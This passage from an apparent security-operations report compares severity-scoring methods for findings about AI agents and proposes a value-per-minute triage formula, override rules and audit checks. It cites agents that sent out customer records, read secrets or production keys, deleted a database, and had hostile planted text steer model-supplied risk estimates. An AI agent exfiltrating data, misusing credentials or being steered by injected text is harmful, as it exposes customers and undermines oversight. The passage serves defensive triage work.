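| Records sent | Critical | 9.3, Critical | 1.17, Medium | Immediate |
| Deleted test database | No row | 8.8, High | Critical | Scheduled |
| Missing logs | No row | 8.9, High | Nothing to score | Out-of-cycle |
| Security test | Critical | 9.3, Critical | 1.36, High | Out-of-cycle |

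### Why the grades differ

The methods agree only in ranking the ignored injection at or near the bottom. AIVSS still rates it Medium because more than half of the score comes from the research assistant's general abilities.

The records sent and the security test get the same grade under Microsoft's table and AIVSS, because both methods grade the flaw and the two findings share the same one. The SSVC tree grades them differently because a tester is not a real attacker. ClawSentry also grades them differently, but it wrongly ranks the test as more severe because the tester's planted text was easier to recognise than the attacker's. The scope profile that an operator can attach to a session would not correct this. According to Wang and colleagues, the profile can make a decision stricter but does not change the scoring tiers' verdicts.

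AIVSS scores the credential read slightly above the theft of 40,000 records, even though no data left the company in the credential read, because the base score reflects what someone could do with a production key. OWASP tells users to treat both as simply Critical, so half the findings in the queue share the top rating.

The methods disagree most about the deleted test database. ClawSentry gives it the highest grade in the queue, and the SSVC tree gives it one of the lowest. ClawSentry's grade is based on the command, which would be just as destructive on a production database, while the tree's grade depends on which system the agent damaged. The stricter grade makes sense for a gateway that must quickly allow or block a command. An analyst who reads the alert the next morning and has a backup available has little reason to handle this finding first.

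The grade for the missing logs depends heavily on which SSVC tree is used. The outcomes in CISA's own tree (CISA, 2022) run from "Track" (no action needed yet) through "Track*" and "Attend" to "Act". If nobody is known to have exploited the logging failure, an attacker can't automate it, and it gives only partial control, the outcome is Track, however important the affected system is. In CERT/CC's tree, the outcome is out-of-cycle because the agent is so powerful, and it would be immediate if the agent could threaten the whole organisation.

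CISA also offers no "unknown" answer. Its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events, which requires reliable records of them. Few teams will have records of what their agents tend to do when the logs are missing.

### What each factor contributes

The table shows where each method takes a factor into account and which finding is most affected by it.

| Factor | Microsoft | AIVSS | ClawSentry | SSVC tree | Finding most affected |
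|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | Disclosure rows only | Through the base score | Security role of the file | Yes | Records sent |
| Agent privilege | No | Tools and identity | Danger of the tool used | Yes | Missing logs |
| Exploitability | Clicks and ease of attack | Base score and threat multiplier | No | Yes | Records sent |
| Autonomy | No | Yes | No | Yes | Missing logs, slightly |
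| Reversibility | No | Only as mitigation | No | No | Deleted test database |
| Reach into other systems | No | Base score and multi-agent | No | Yes | Credential read |
| Confidence | No | No | Mixed into the score | No | Security test |

If the customer service agent had sent out published brochures instead of customer records, the SSVC outcome would have dropped from immediate to out-of-cycle, the same as for the credential read, but ClawSentry's score would not have changed. Data sensitivity clearly affects the size of a loss, but support for any particular weight comes from practical experience, such as Datadog's decision to limit its detection to credentials and some personal data. The evaluations of ClawSentry and RATION counted successful attacks, so they can't show how much more a payroll file should count than a memo.

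Privilege affects the grade of the missing logs most. If the read-only research assistant had lost an hour of logs, the AIVSS score would be 6.7 instead of 8.9, and the SSVC decision would be "defer". The evidence for grading by privilege is mixed. Capability alone did poorly at identifying unfamiliar injection attacks in Zhang and colleagues' test, but that test measured which calls were dangerous, not how much damage each one could do. Privilege therefore belongs in the estimate of loss and should not raise a team's confidence that an attack is happening.

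In the CERT/CC tree, an agent's privilege depends on more than its permissions. The *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* uses three supporting tables to assess an agent's power. *AIVSS Execution Power* ranges from "constrained" to "high leverage", depending on how freely the agent can act and use external systems. In *AIVSS Predictability and Influence*, the "verifiable" level is only for agents whose behaviour is traceable and backed by strong logging. The server agent can't meet that standard with an hour missing from its logs, so the finding itself weakens the case for treating the agent as well controlled.

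The SSVC grade for the records sent depends on how the tree defines "active" exploitation. The definition requires shared evidence and credible public reporting, and a company that has just discovered a theft in its own logs has neither. An analyst who followed it literally would choose "public proof of concept", and the theft would drop to out-of-cycle, the same grade as the security test. A team that uses the tree for incidents should count its own evidence as active exploitation.

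For published flaws, exploitation data is among the better-supported factors, because researchers can compare predictions such as EPSS with later attacks. CISA advises analysts to time-stamp their answers, since the state of exploitation often changes. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* describes a newer decision tree for government agencies. It has four yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Like EPSS, the catalogue doesn't cover a company's own combination of agent, tools and permissions.

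Autonomy hardly changes the order. Setting it to zero for every agent in AIVSS would lower the score for the missing logs from 8.9 to 8.5 and for the deleted test database from 8.8 to 8.6. The two findings would swap places, but both would still be High. There is a stronger case for using autonomy to set urgency, because an agent that acts without approval can do a lot before anyone responds, as OpenAI's agents did when they read hundreds of secrets in July 2026.

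None of the methods has a factor for reversibility. In AIVSS, an assessor could count a backup as strong mitigation, which would lower the score for the deleted test database from 8.8 to 5.9, but should do so only if someone has checked that the backup restores. CISA's tree has a level called "irreversible", but it covers disasters such as multiple deaths or the collapse of a financial system. The argument for including reversibility is that a team can restore a database and revoke a key but can't recall 40,000 customer records. This argument is based on reasoning rather than benchmark data, because the benchmarks record whether an attack succeeded and not whether anyone could undo it.

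How far the harm can spread determines the credential read's grade in the SSVC tree. If the key opened only a test account, the outcome would fall from out-of-cycle to scheduled. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation* likewise separates isolated agents from those that use outside signals or work with other agents. CISA's guide handles credentials less well. It counts their disclosure as total impact if they give full control of the component with the flaw, but the coding agent's key opens a different system. The 2026 intrusions, in which agents used stolen credentials to get further into companies' systems, support giving reach substantial weight, but they are individual cases and don't show how many points it deserves.

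Confidence is the best measured, for example by the verdicts of Uber's analysts, but it influences the grades least. Once an analyst confirms that the security test was scheduled, the probability of a real theft falls almost to zero, but all four methods still give the test the same grade. This is correct for severity but would be a serious mistake for priority, because analysts would spend time on the test that they need for the real theft.

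### Value per minute

A team can combine these factors into an order of work by estimating how much loss each minute of review would prevent:

value per minute = probability that the finding is true × loss avoided ÷ minutes to check

Suppose one finding has a probability of 0.9, a loss of 10 and a checking time of 10 minutes. Its value is 0.9 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Another has a probability of 0.2, a loss of 200 and a checking time of 20 minutes. Its value is 0.2 × 200 ÷ 20 = 2.0, so it goes first even though it is less certain.

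The loss has to include only what a reviewer can still prevent. By the time someone opens the alert about the records sent, those records are gone, but the reviewer may be able to stop the agent from sending more. The probability has to refer to the claim that the loss depends on. The server agent's logs are certainly missing, but the loss depends on whether something harmful happened during that hour.

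The estimates below are invented, with losses in thousands of dollars.

| Finding | Claim to check | Probability | Loss avoided | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records sent | The address is not a legitimate recipient | 0.50 | 200 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Credential read | The agent exposed a working key | 0.80 | 50 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Security test | The activity was not the scheduled test | 0.02 | 200 | 5 | 0.8 |
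| Missing logs | Something harmful happened in that hour | 0.05 | 500 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Deleted test database | Someone still needs the database | 0.95 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Ignored injection | Someone planted the text to steer agents | 0.90 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The security test comes third even though it is almost certainly harmless, because checking the schedule takes five minutes and a mistake would be serious. The deleted test database is fifth, although ClawSentry graded it highest.

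Dividing by time gives the best result when a team can review only part of its queue and each review is short compared with the time available. It can fail near the end of a shift. With only 10 minutes left, an analyst would get nothing from starting a 20-minute investigation and should take the 10-minute one. If the team will review everything that day, the order matters only because of harm that builds up while findings wait, so the loss in the formula should be the loss caused by delay.

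### How fragile the order is

Small changes in the estimates can reverse the order of the top two findings. The credential read moves ahead if the probability for the records sent drops below 0.4, if checking the address takes more than 25 minutes, or if the key could cause a loss of more than $62,500.

The rank of the missing-logs finding is much less stable. An analyst who guessed a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.05 would put it second, and one who guessed 0.005 would put it last. People find it hard to tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance without records of similar cases, so the formula can't reliably rank this finding.

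A range shows the uncertainty in an estimate better than a single number does. Suppose the product of probability and loss could be too high or too low by a factor of three for every finding.

| Finding | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Records sent | 1.7 | 15 |
| Credential read | 1.3 | 12 |
| Security test | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Missing logs | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| Deleted test database | 0.06 | 0.6 |
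| Ignored injection | 0.06 | 0.5 |

Even with errors this large, the records sent and the credential read still rank above the bottom three. The order within each group is uncertain, and the security test could belong to either group. A team could use the formula to sort findings into two or three groups and let analysts choose within each one. Reporting a value such as 4.17 would suggest more precision than the guesses have.

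### When a fixed rule should override the formula

A team should respond before investigating when the response costs much less than the expected loss from waiting. If revoking the production key costs $1,000 in disruption, and leaving it active has an expected cost of 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000, the team should revoke it first and find out afterwards why the agent opened the file. The same reasoning supports suspending the customer service agent's outgoing e-mail while an analyst checks the address.

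A fixed rule is also better when nobody can estimate the probability. If logs are missing for an agent that can administer production systems, a team could require someone to find the cause within an hour, similar to OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts. Legal deadlines for reporting a data breach should override the formula too.

Rules can also protect the order of findings from the kind of hostile text that Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested. If a model supplies the probability or the loss, an attacker could push a finding down the queue by influencing either number. A rule requiring a person to review any transfer of customer records to an unlisted address would prevent this, provided the model can't alter the facts that trigger the rule.

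Each rule takes up some of the analysts' review time, so a team should count how often it applies. ClawSentry's rule for dangerous commands may be suitable for pausing a command, but putting every such command at the top of the analysts' queue would often rank deleted test data above stolen customer data. If findings covered by the rules fill the working day, analysts never reach the ones the formula is meant to rank.

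### Checking the grades

A team that reviews only its highest-ranked findings won't discover the serious ones it ranked too low. It also needs to set aside time to review a random sample of alerts it closed or graded Low.

Suppose there are 2,000 such alerts in a month, and analysts review 100 of them without finding a mistake. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate is then about 3 divided by the sample size. So the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 60 alerts. A sample of 300 with no mistakes would lower the limit to 1%, or about 20 alerts. Those 300 reviews would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

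Sampling more heavily where mistakes would do more harm makes better use of review time. If 200 of the 2,000 alerts concern agents with high privileges, the team could review 50 of those and 50 of the remaining 1,800. It then has to weight each group's results by the group's size. If it found two mistakes in the alerts about privileged agents and none elsewhere, it would estimate about 8 mistakes in total (2 ÷ 50 × 200). Treating the 100 alerts as a single random sample would wrongly give 40.

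The analysts should not know the original grade, because seeing a "Low" label would encourage them to look for reasons to agree with it. Including some alerts with high grades would keep them from assuming that everything in the sample is harmless. They should also record the potential loss from each mistake, because one overlooked production key may matter more than 20 overlooked scans of a public website.

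The team should also check whether different people give the same alert the same grade. The percentage of alerts they agree on can mislead when most alerts are harmless. Suppose two analysts grade the same 100 alerts as Low or High, and each grades 10 of them High. They agree on 85 Low and 5 High, or 90% of the alerts. If each had chosen 10 alerts at random to grade High, they would still be expected to agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

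Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here *κ* is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For severity scales with more than two levels, a weighted version of *κ* counts a disagreement between Low and Critical as worse than one between High and Critical.

When analysts grade a finding differently, comparing their answers on each factor shows where they disagree. For the missing logs, raising any one of the server agent's partial ratings from 0.5 to 1 would change the AIVSS score from 8.9 to 9.2 and the grade from High to Critical. If analysts disagree on one of those ratings, a clearer definition of that factor would help more than a general instruction to be consistent. In the SSVC tree, two analysts might disagree about the records sent only because one accepts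 the company's own logs as proof of active exploitation.

High agreement doesn't make the grades right, because analysts who rely on the same vendor's labels will tend to make the same mistakes. When later evidence settles a case, such as cloud logs that show whether anyone used an exposed key, the team should compare the outcome with the original grade and probability. If analysts estimated a 50% chance of misuse for each of 100 keys and attackers used only 5, future estimates for similar keys should be much lower.
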